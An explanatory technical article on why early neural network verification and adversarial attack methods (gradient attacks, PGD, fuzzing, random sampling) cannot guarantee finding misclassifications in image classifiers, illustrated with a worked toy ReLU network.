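# Why early neural network verification methods could not guarantee finding a misclassification

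## What a guarantee of finding a misclassification means

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that aims to prove or refute statements about what a neural network outputs over a whole set of inputs. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "automobile" or "frog". In 2013 and 2014, researchers reported that a network that labels a picture correctly can mislabel an altered copy so similar that a person hardly sees the difference. The altered copy is usually called an adversarial example.

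Over the next few years, researchers developed many methods for producing adversarial examples, and a few tried to prove that none existed near a given picture. Then Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that existing attacks could miss a misclassified picture even when one existed, and proposed a search guaranteed to find one. To judge the objection and the proposal, we need to know exactly what such a guarantee means.

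### The classifier and its margin

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, each of which feeds only the next. Every neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the step for a whole layer as

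z′ = σ(Wz + b)

where z holds the outputs of the previous layer, W the weights, b the biases, and σ is the activation function. Training fixes W and b. A verifier comes in afterwards and treats them as known constants.

The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, u). When u is negative, the ReLU is off and outputs zero. Otherwise it is on and outputs u. As long as no ReLU switches between on and off, a ReLU network is a linear function, which solvers handle well. An older activation function, the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and has no straight segments.

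The last layer produces one score for each class, and the network's label is the class with the highest score. The margin m(x) of an input x is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If a picture of a car scores 3.1 for "automobile", 2.4 for "truck" and less for every other class, its margin is 0.7. If the margin is negative, the network misclassifies the input. If it is zero, the correct class ties with another for the highest score. Authors differ on whether to count a tie as an error, and this report does not.

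### The region

A misclassification matters here only if it lies close to an input x₀ that the network classifies correctly. The region around x₀ is the set of inputs that should all receive the same class as x₀. The standard definition includes every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a chosen radius and the double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ region is a box in which every pixel may move independently by up to ε. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates. Huang and colleagues use the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean distance. Liu and colleagues note that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are popular in verification because they let the region be written as a set of linear constraints.

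Even a small region contains an enormous number of pictures. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test questions that lets each number move up or down by as much as 2/255, which is two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. If we count only pictures that an image file can store, each number has up to five possible values, which makes as many as 5 to the power 3,072 pictures, a figure with more than 2,100 digits.

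The choice of region is also an assumption. Ideally, the region would be the set of all pictures that a person would give the same label, but Huang and colleagues concede that this set is difficult, if not impossible, to define precisely. Verification methods use a box or a ball instead. Any guarantee then holds only for that box or ball, so a proof for a radius of 2/255 does not cover a radius of 3/255.

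### The question and its negation

With a margin and a region, the verification question is a single line:

for all x in the region, m(x) ≥ 0.

Its negation is:

there is an x in the region with m(x) < 0.

An input of the second kind is a counterexample, and for images it is the adversarial example of the opening paragraph. The two lines are logical opposites, so deciding whether one is true also decides the other, but they require very different evidence. One counterexample settles the question, and anybody can check it by confirming that it lies in the region and running the network on it once. The VNN-COMP organisers rely on this check because they generally do not know the right answers to their own questions. When two tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation and check the input it submits. There is no comparably quick check for the answer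 "safe". Even if a million inputs have positive margins, another input in the region could still be misclassified, unless something else is known about how m behaves between them.

Every input that a method tries gives an upper limit on the lowest margin in the region, since the lowest margin cannot be higher than one already seen. Attacks try to reduce this upper limit. A proof of safety needs a lower limit of at least zero, so a verifier must also account for inputs that it never runs.

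### A network small enough to work out by hand

A network with one input and four ReLU neurons is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Its margin is

m(x) = 0.8 + 0.4 ReLU(x) − 30 ReLU(x − 0.70) + 60 ReLU(x − 0.75) − 30 ReLU(x − 0.80)

and the region runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 around the input x = 0.5. (For a true two-class classifier, let m(x) be the score of the correct class and give the other class a constant score of 0.) Call this the example network.

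At x = 0.5 only the first ReLU is on, and the margin is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, so the network classifies the central input correctly. The margin rises from 0.8 at x = 0 to 1.08 at x = 0.70, where the second ReLU switches on with its weight of −30 and changes the slope from 0.4 to −29.6. At x = 0.75 the margin is 0.8 + 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.4. The third ReLU then changes the slope to +30.4, and the margin reaches 1.12 at x = 0.80, where the fourth ReLU returns the slope to 0.4.

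The falling line crosses zero at 0.70 + 1.08/29.6, or about 0.7365, and the rising line crosses zero at 0.75 + 0.4/30.4, or about 0.7632. All the counterexamples lie between those two points and fill 2.7% of the region.

The safe twin is the same network with 20, 40 and 20 in place of 30, 60 and 30. Its margin dips in the same place, but only to 0.8 + 0.3 − 1.0 = 0.1, its lowest value in the region.

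| x | Example network | Safe twin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.75 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The two functions are identical outside the interval from 0.70 to 0.80, because the three large terms cancel once all of them are on. A method that runs the network without looking at its weights, and tries only inputs outside that interval, gets the same outputs from both networks and so must give both the same verdict. Since "safe" would be wrong for the example network and "unsafe" would be wrong for the twin, the only defensible verdict is "unknown".

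### Finding, deciding, and not being wrong

People ask several different things of a method under the name of a guarantee, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A method has what may be called a discovery guarantee if it returns a counterexample whenever the region it searches contains one. Finding a counterexample on one run does not establish this guarantee. An attack that tries x = 0.75 on the example network finds a counterexample, but it might miss one in another region.

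A method can correctly decide whether a counterexample exists without producing one. Some of the algorithms that Liu and colleagues survey compute the set of outputs that the network can reach. For the example network, the exact set of margins runs from −0.4 to 1.2, which proves that a misclassification exists but not that it is near 0.75. Finding an input need not be hard if the method can also decide smaller regions. One can halve the region, use the method to check each half, keep a half that contains a counterexample, and run the network at its midpoint. In the example, the first halving leaves the interval from 0.5 to 1, whose midpoint is 0.75.

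A verifier is sound if it answers "safe" only when the region contains no counterexample. Soundness is the property that matters most to someone relying on the answer, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150 points. But soundness is easy for a method that rarely gives a definite answer to achieve, and even a program that prints "unknown" for every question is sound.

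A discovery guarantee also does not ensure that a method always gives an answer. A search that tries ever finer sets of points and never stops must eventually test a point between 0.7365 and 0.7632 on the example network, so it has a discovery guarantee of a sort. On the safe twin, it runs forever. Its user can never conclude from its failure to find a misclassification that the region is safe, because the search has no rule for when the points are close enough together.

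### What "unknown" leaves open

Most fast verifiers are sound but sometimes answer "unknown". They compute a valid lower limit on the margin, which may be below the true minimum. If the limit is at least zero, the region is safe. If it is negative and the verifier has found no counterexample, it cannot tell whether the region contains a misclassification or the limit is just too low. A limit of −3, for instance, would be valid for both the example network, whose lowest margin is −0.4, and its safe twin, whose lowest margin is 0.1, so the verifier would answer "unknown" for both.

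Such a verifier misses the counterexample in the example network in a different way from an attack. An attack that tried 0, 0.5 and 1 never examined the inputs near 0.75, so its result does not depend on them. The verifier's limit covers every input in the region, including those near 0.75, so no correct calculation could have raised it to zero. The user therefore knows that the verifier has not ruled out a counterexample, but still does not have the misclassified input. The verifier fails to meet a discovery guarantee, just as the attack does.

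Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain inputs chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks had failed to find, including an attack that started from 1,000 random points and took 5,000 steps from each. They then tested seven configurations of well-known verifiers, with a limit of 100 seconds per question. The networks with two convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter all over an image) contained 34 of the planted counterexamples. None of the configurations found any of these 34, and none declared a region containing one safe. On a few other networks, some verifiers wrongly answered "safe", and the researchers traced some of these errors to a programming fault.

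The experiment used counterexamples selected for their resistance to attack, so these figures don't estimate how often attacks fail on ordinary networks. It does show that an attack and a verifier can both fail to find a counterexample without the verifier giving a wrong answer.

### Two meanings of "complete"

Some authors use "complete" to describe a guarantee about properties that hold, rather than a guarantee of finding a misclassification. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, uses the word the same way, calling methods with loose bounds incomplete because they can return "don't know" when a property is true.

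Szász and colleagues point out that, under this definition, any heuristic attack is complete if it returns "true" whenever it fails to find a counterexample. A safe region contains no counterexamples, so the attack always correctly returns "true" there. It is also unsound, because it returns "true" when a counterexample exists but the search misses it. Such an attack is always right on the safe twin, but on the example network it is right only if it happens to hit the dent.

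Liu and colleagues use "complete" in this sense in their introduction, but their formal definition, a few pages later, is different: a complete solver never returns "unknown", and when it returns "violated" the property really is violated. The relabelled attack also meets this definition. Termination, meaning that the solver stops after finitely many steps, is a separate property. A verifier that proves every safe region safe and answers "unknown" on every unsafe one is complete in the first sense but not in the second. Its "unknown" would imply that the region is unsafe, because a safe region would have received a proof, but the user would still have no misclassified input to look at.

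The relevant sense is stricter than either. A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends with a proof of safety or a counterexample, never with "unknown". Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) call nearly the same thing a Boolean guarantee in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. A complete verifier that is also sound is guaranteed to find a counterexample if the region contains one, because soundness rules out the answer "safe" and completeness rules out "unknown".

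| Method | Returns a counterexample whenever one exists | Never wrongly answers "safe" | Always reaches a verdict | Can prove a region safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that reports "nothing found" | no | yes | no | no |
| Attack that answers "safe" on failure | no | no | yes | no |
| Sound verifier that may answer "unknown" | no | yes | no | sometimes |
| Sound and complete verifier | yes | yes | yes, given enough time | yes |

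A verifier that is guaranteed to find a misclassification, if one exists, given enough time may still not finish within a practical time limit. While preparing questions for the 2026 competition, an organiser ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that later won, on 60,000 robustness questions with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%, and on 14% of the questions for one of the six networks.

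### What the 2016 objection claimed, and about whom

Huang and colleagues put the objection most clearly in the 2017 revision of their paper, where they wrote that existing attacks "do not guarantee that they will find a misclassified image" in the region, "even if such an image exists". In the terms above, attacks lack a discovery guarantee. An earlier version of the paper objected instead, at the same point, that attacks do not guarantee that the images they produce will be misclassified. That is the lesser fault, because running the network once on such an image shows whether the attack failed, whereas nothing in an attack's output shows that it missed a counterexample.

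The sentence closes a list of attacks. The first is the optimisation method Christian Szegedy and colleagues used to look for the smallest change that alters a label. This search can get stuck in one of many local minima that are not the lowest point overall. Next are faster methods that step in a direction given by the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with each pixel. The list ends with an evolutionary algorithm that mutates a population of images, and with ordinary distortions such as JPEG compression and random cropping. The introduction to the revision names two methods for contrast, Szegedy's and an attack by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues that picks out the most influential pixels.

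Huang and colleagues also criticised earlier work that reasons with constraints instead of trying inputs, but for other reasons. They wrote that a method by Osbert Bastani and colleagues, which replaces the full problem with an easier linear one, verifies only an approximation of the property. The earlier version of their paper had counted this method among those without the guarantee. They criticised the 2010 verifier of Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, which approximates the sigmoid with constraints, mainly for its small scale, since it worked with six neurons, three of them hidden. They also criticised the scale of Reluplex, an exact solver that appeared after the first version of their paper, though they acknowledged that its search is complete.

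The guarantee for the original tool, DLV, covers a given region and a given set of small changes to the input. It extends to the whole region only if those changes are fine enough that no misclassification can lie between one step and the next. Liu and colleagues therefore describe DLV as sound under that assumption.

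## Trying inputs one at a time: gradient attacks, mutation and random sampling

Nearly every attack that Huang and colleagues list runs the network on an input, uses the result to choose another, and stops when it finds a misclassification or runs out of time. Whether an attack can miss a misclassification depends on how it chooses the next input. Most use the gradient, which takes little computation even for a picture with thousands of pixels but describes the network only very close to the input just tried.

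### The smallest change that alters the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the picture closest to x that the network gives a chosen wrong label l. If r is the change to the picture and f(x + r) the resulting label, the problem is to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r in [0, 1]ⁿ.

The last condition keeps each of the n pixel values in its legal range, here 0 to 1, so the method is called box-constrained optimisation. Solving this problem exactly for every wrong label would guarantee finding a misclassification if the region contained one, because the solver would return the closest misclassified picture. If that picture lay outside the region, the region would be safe.

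Szegedy and colleagues could not solve it exactly. A label changes in jumps, which gives an optimiser nothing to follow, so they put a smooth penalty in place of the condition on the label and minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is low when the network assigns label l with confidence, and c sets the price of changing the picture. As Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner describe the method in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), it tries different values of c to find the one that gives the closest misclassified picture. For each c, a standard algorithm called L-BFGS moves downhill, using the gradients it has already computed to estimate how the surface curves.

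This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no dip other than its lowest point. Neural networks are not convex in general, so Szegedy and colleagues, who invented the attack, wrote that the result was an approximation. On this point, the 2016 objection repeated a limitation they had already stated.

The example network shows what can go wrong. Take the margin itself as the loss, so that the attack minimises c|x − 0.5| + m(x). For every c between 0 and 5.6, the lowest value of this sum in the region is at x = 0.75, in the middle of the misclassified inputs, so an exact minimiser would succeed. Now start at 0.5 and only ever go downhill in small steps. If c is below 0.4, the sum falls towards the left and the search ends at x = 0. If c is above 0.4, the sum rises in both directions and the search never leaves 0.5. No value of c leads it to 0.75.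 (A real L-BFGS run varies the length of its steps and might land there by luck.)

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

J is the training loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and taking the sign keeps only the direction for each pixel. Every pixel therefore changes by the full ε, up or down, which moves the image to a corner of the ℓ∞ region.

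The formula comes from treating the cost as a linear function of the picture. For a linear classifier with two classes and a margin of w·x + b, the step lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and no other change within the box can lower it further. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the method is exact for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. One step is then enough to check the whole region, which is safe if the margin is positive at the corner the step reaches.

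This assurance does not hold for networks with hidden layers. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the method made a classifier without hidden layers mislabel 99.9% of the altered pictures. A network with hidden layers mislabelled 89.4%. For the other 10.6%, the experiment shows only that the network correctly labelled one corner of each region.

At x = 0.5 in the example network, the margin has a slope of 0.4. The three ReLUs that create the dent are off there, so their weights of −30, 60 and −30 do not affect the gradient, and the safe twin has the same gradient at that point. The method steps left by the full radius to lower the margin and lands on x = 0, where the margin is 0.8, so the attack fails.

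A gradient attack can also fail when the gradient points the right way. Suppose the central input is 0.72 and the radius is 0.1. The slope there is −29.6, so the attack increases the input to 0.82, where the margin is 1.13, and skips the misclassified inputs in between.

### Changing the most influential pixels

The other attack that Huang and colleagues singled out alters a few pixels heavily instead of all of them slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, compute the derivative of every class probability Fⱼ with respect to every pixel xᵢ, a table that mathematicians call the Jacobian. To push the picture towards a target class t, they give pixel i the score

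S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all j ≠ t|

A pixel scores zero if brightening it would make the target class less probable or the other classes together more probable. The basic algorithm changes the pixel with the highest score, recomputes the table, and repeats until the network outputs the target class or the change reaches a set limit.

Few single pixels met both conditions on handwritten digits, so Papernot and colleagues chose pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel greatly raises the target class's output but also slightly raises the other classes' outputs, while a second pixel slightly lowers the target's output and greatly lowers the others. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair does. Similarly, a group of three could meet them when no pair does, but a 784-pixel image has about 307,000 pairs and 80 million triples, and Papernot and colleagues note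 that larger groups take more computation to search.

The search is also greedy. In the digit experiments, the algorithm set each chosen pixel to full brightness and then removed it from the list of candidates, so it could not undo an early choice that turned out badly. It reached the target class in 97.10% of attempts and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. A suitable alteration may still have existed in the 2.90% of attempts that failed.

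The example network has only one pixel to choose. If we turn the network's two scores into probabilities, the rule for brightening gives that pixel a score of zero at x = 0.5, and the matching rule for darkening again decreases x towards 0.

### Many small steps from many starting points

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, became the standard attack soon after the 2016 objection. It repeats the gradient sign step with a shorter stride. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in essentially this form:

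xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Here L is the loss, α is the step length, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the region back to the nearest permitted value. Because the attack recomputes the gradient after each step, it can follow a curve that a single step would miss. It can also start from a random point in the region instead of the central input, and restart from another if it fails.

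From x = 0.5 with steps of 0.01, PGD needs fifty steps to reach x = 0 on the example network, where the projection holds it. Other starting points lead elsewhere:

| Starting point | Slope of the margin | Where the descent ends |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.70 | 0.4 | x = 0, margin 0.8 |
| Between 0.70 and 0.75 | −29.6 | near 0.75, misclassified |
| Between 0.75 and 0.80 | 30.4 | near 0.75, misclassified |
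| Between 0.80 and 1 | 0.4 | slides left into the dent, misclassified |

The attack therefore succeeds only from starts above 0.70. One start chosen uniformly at random fails with probability 0.7, and ten independent starts all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. Restarts help a lot here because the starts that lead to a misclassified input make up 30% of the region, more than ten times the share of the misclassified inputs.

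Even from a good starting point, a run can miss the misclassified inputs if its steps are too long. With steps of 0.05, a run that begins at 0.82 moves to 0.77, where the margin is 0.21, and then to 0.72, where it is 0.49. The slope has the opposite sign at 0.72, so the next step goes back to 0.77. The run then alternates between these two points forever and never reaches the misclassified inputs between them.

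*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that, for a sufficiently wide network, a small radius and small steps, PGD will with high probability end close to a local minimum of the quantity it is reducing. The proof does not establish which local minimum that will be. On the example network, x = 0 is a local minimum within the region.

Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that this matters less than one would expect. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five test images. The runs ended at many different points spread widely over the region, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with significantly higher loss than PGD does, but conceded that isolated inputs with much higher loss could still exist. That possibility matters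 for a guarantee of finding a misclassification. If the starting points that lead PGD to such an input make up one millionth of the region, 100,000 random starts will miss them all with a probability of about 0.90.

Other experiments show that a few starts are often too few. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack had an accuracy of 57.2% under a 100-step attack without restarts. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, lowered the accuracy to 52.9% using 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, though the difference is approximate because he tested a smaller sample of 1,000 pictures. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reran PGD with three random starts per picture on vision transformers and on CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with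 text. The attack succeeded more often on all four datasets. The network does not change between starts, so any picture that is misclassified only after a later start had a counterexample that the earlier run missed.

### Attacks checked against exact solvers

Restarting an attack more times can reveal misclassifications that earlier runs missed, but it can't show on how many images the attack still misses one. Finding that number requires running an exact solver on the same images, which is possible only for networks small enough for the solver to finish.

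Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used the solver Reluplex to find how close the nearest misclassified picture was to an original, for a digit classifier with three layers of 24 neurons. They ran 90 searches, one for each of the nine wrong labels on each of ten pictures. Each search began with Carlini and Wagner's attack, a refinement of Szegedy's penalty method, which produced a misclassified picture at some distance from the original. They then used Reluplex to check whether a closer one existed, and kept halving the range of possible distances until they knew the smallest one to within 0.001.

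With the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network. The attack's images were at an average distance of 0.042, and the closest possible ones were at 0.038. Reluplex finished 81 searches on a version of the network trained to resist attack, where the corresponding averages were 0.211 and 0.193. The average improvement was about 12% for both networks.

Carlini and colleagues read this as good news for attacks, and I agree for anyone who wants only a rough measure of a network's robustness. But in many instances the gap was larger than the average, with the closest misclassified picture 30% or 40% nearer than the one the attack had found. If the attack's best picture is at distance 0.10 and the true minimum is 0.06, a user checking a radius of 0.08 would wrongly conclude from the attack that there was no misclassified picture within it.

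The worst cases had the same cause as the failure on the example network. The gradient at first led away from the closest misclassified picture, and the search settled in a worse local minimum. The descent did find that picture when it started a small step towards it from the original. Small random steps did not help much, which suggests that restarts do not always fix the problem.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared PGD with an exact solver on a larger scale and at fixed radii, which is closer to the verification problem. Four of the paper's digit classifiers had the same design, but each was trained to withstand a different radius. The solver reached a definite answer for every test picture on these four, so the number of pictures on which PGD missed a misclassification is known exactly.

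| Radius ε | Misclassified before any change | PGD finds a misclassification | Exact solver finds one | Share of vulnerable pictures PGD misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the others. It leaves out the pictures that the network mislabels without any alteration, since an attack doesn't have to search for those. At a radius of 0.1, for example, 4.38 − 1.89 = 2.49% of the pictures were labeled correctly but had a counterexample. PGD failed to find one for 0.27% of all the pictures, or about one in nine of that group. At a radius of 0.4, it missed more than four in ten.

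Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss a misclassification when the closest one lay near the edge of the region. This makes sense because the misclassified inputs then occupy only a small part of the region. PGD never found a misclassification where the solver had failed to find one.

Both comparisons date from 2017 and concern digit classifiers that are tiny by current standards. A modern attack with more restarts would probably have missed fewer of the same pictures, so 43% is not a reliable estimate of how often attacks fail in general. The comparisons do show that even a strong attack on a simple network can miss often enough to distort a measurement.

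On larger networks, where exact solvers cannot finish, comparing two attacks can show that one missed a closer misclassified input. Any successful attack gives an upper limit on the smallest distance at which the network errs, so the attack with the higher limit has missed one. Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues made this comparison in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) and found that Carlini and Wagner's attack usually got closer to the original picture than PGD did. But even when two attacks give the same limit, both may have missed a closer misclassified input.

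### When the gradient is hidden

Everything so far assumes that the gradient contains useful information. Suppose a designer rounds x to the nearest hundredth before passing it to the example network. The output is then flat except for small jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. It succeeds only if the starting point is already misclassified, so the chance of success for one random start falls from 30% to 3%. The network is no safer, because the misclassified share of the region has grown slightly, from 2.7% to 3%.

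Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients when a defence is designed to cause it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three types. A defence can shatter the gradient, as rounding does, so that it is missing or wrong. It can add randomness, so that the gradient changes from one run to the next. Or it can pass the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows extremely large.

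Such defences did well in published tests. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers developed attacks that got around each of the three types. Against random defences, for example, they averaged the gradient over the randomness. Rounding is easy to defeat in the example network because the attacker can leave it out when computing the gradient and put it back when checking the result.

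In these cases the counterexamples already existed, but the original attacks missed them because the networks' gradients were masked, not because the counterexamples were rare. Testers commonly used a list of five warning signs to try to rule out masking before trusting a failed attack. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can pass this check and still appear robust because its gradient is hidden.

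### Mutation, fuzzing and coverage

A search that doesn't use the gradient avoids the errors that following it can cause. One such attack on the 2016 list was an evolutionary algorithm that Anh Nguyen and colleagues had used to produce pictures that mean nothing to a person but that a network labels with confidence, such as a patch of noise labelled as a television. Papernot and colleagues point out that these pictures have no original class. The algorithm was not designed to find a mislabelled neighbour of a correctly labelled picture, so it offers no assurance of finding one.

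Software testers use a more systematic form of mutation called fuzzing. A fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, picks one, alters it, runs the program and keeps the altered input if the program did something new. For neural networks, "something new" often means an increase in neuron coverage, the fraction of neurons that at least one test has activated above some threshold. This follows the reasoning in ordinary software testing that a line of code no test has executed may contain an undiscovered fault.

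The analogy fails on the example network. A single test at x = 1 turns on all four ReLUs, so coverage reaches 100%, and the margin there is 1.2. The fault is in a particular combination, with the first two ReLUs on and the last one off, or with the third just coming on. Coverage counts neurons individually, so it does not track combinations.

*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) describes a fuzzer that gives an input a priority of 10 for activating a new neuron and 100 for violating the property, so it returns most often to inputs that have already led to a violation. Half of the time it mutates inputs with gradient steps, and otherwise with random noise or random moves towards the edges of the region. Its main novelty is speed, because it handles all the questions about a given network in a single batch on a graphics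 processor, while older fuzzers alter one input at a time. It also adjusts the size of each change to the width of the region.

Researchers tested the batch fuzzer on six networks and more than 400 questions, comparing it with their own implementation of the traditional loop. The fuzzer tried 5 to 40 times as many inputs per second. On traffic signs, it found 75,208 violations in 60 seconds, while the traditional loop found 19,229 with 60 seconds for each question. Both reached 100% neuron coverage, so coverage could not explain the fourfold difference.

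These totals count misclassified inputs, and the traffic-sign test had at most 45 questions, so it averaged well over a thousand violations per question. A fuzzer can raise such a count by repeatedly searching a region where it has already found violations. The total therefore does not show how many regions contain a counterexample that the fuzzer failed to find, which is the number that matters for a discovery guarantee. Zhang and Sui do not claim a guarantee. They say fuzzing complements verifiers by finding counterexamples quickly, but cannot certify safety.

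### Sampling at random

The simplest search of all picks inputs uniformly at random from the region. It is also the easiest to analyse. If the counterexamples fill a share p of the region, one sample misses them with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples all miss with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ.

In the example network, p is about 0.0267. A hundred samples all miss with probability 0.067, and 512 samples all miss with probability below one in a million. As long as p is above zero, taking more samples can make the chance of missing as small as one likes. But nobody knows p in advance, so nobody can say how many samples are enough.

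For images, p can be extremely small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the region to search has 3,072 dimensions. Suppose the misclassified inputs form a box that spans 99% of the permitted range in every dimension. The box fills only 0.99 to the power 3,072 of the region, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion, and it would take about 18 trillion random samples to have an even chance of hitting it. More dimensions do not always make p smaller. If the margin depended on only one of the 3,072 values, in the same way as in the example network, the misclassified inputs would still fill 2.7% of the region.

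A linear margin is a more realistic case, and it shows why gradients, when they work, are so much better than random noise. Suppose all 3,072 weights have the same size, the central input has a margin of 1, and the worst corner of the region has a margin of −1. The gradient sign method goes straight to that corner. A random corner, where a coin toss decides whether each value moves up or down, is misclassified only if the moves together lower the margin by at least half as much as the worst corner does. Most of the random moves cancel, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of a drop that large is at most e⁻³⁸⁴, or about 1 in 10¹⁶⁶.

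Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as pockets that are hard to find by sampling around a picture. Their method reduced one small digit-recognition network's accuracy to 0% with an average distortion of 0.058, whereas random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy pictures to make them more robust, but the networks still mislabelled 86% to 90% of the pictures that the gradient sign method produced. A network trained directly on such pictures mislabelled 17.9%.

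### What a clean sample does prove

If a random sample contains no misclassifications, it still supports a conclusion, though a different one from safety. Suppose N samples are all correct. If the true share of misclassified inputs were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so a large p would make the result very unlikely. Setting the probability at 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit that holds with 95% confidence:

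p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N.

For N = 100, the limit is 2.95%. On the example network, 100 samples include no misclassified input about one time in fifteen. The tester would then correctly state that the share of misclassified inputs is below 2.95%, since it is 2.67%, even though a counterexample exists. More samples without a misclassification would lower the limit, to about one in a million for three million samples, but never to zero.

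Conformal prediction, a newer statistical technique, gives a guarantee of the same type. The tester draws inputs at random, records how the network performs on them, and uses the results to set a bound for the next input drawn in the same way. In the simplest version, the bound is the lowest margin among 99 random inputs. The hundredth input is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so its margin has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being lower than all the others. The technique needs no knowledge of the network's internals, which makes it attractive for networks too large to analyse. The verification tool NNV has a mode based on it. In their entry for *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), NNV's developers wrote that this mode scales better to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

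Whether a bound on the share of misclassified inputs is useful depends on where the inputs come from. If errors arise by chance, say from camera noise, a failure rate below one in a million may be all an engineer needs, provided the noise follows the distribution the tester sampled from. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. In the linear example above, the failure rate for random corners is at most 1 in 10¹⁶⁶, yet an attacker can find a failure in one step.

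### What attacks are good for

None of these methods is guaranteed to find a misclassification when one exists. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey from July 2026, makes this point but also notes that verification requires far more computation, and attacks remain in constant use for good reasons.

A successful attack is conclusive even if the search was crude or the gradient misleading, because running the input through the network confirms the result. When some tools in the 2025 competition misreported or omitted their counterexamples' outputs, the organisers discarded all the reported outputs and ran the submitted inputs through the network themselves. Attacks are also fast. Zhang and Sui's fuzzer found its first violation within about a second on every benchmark, whereas Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight processors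 to check the full test set for one small network.

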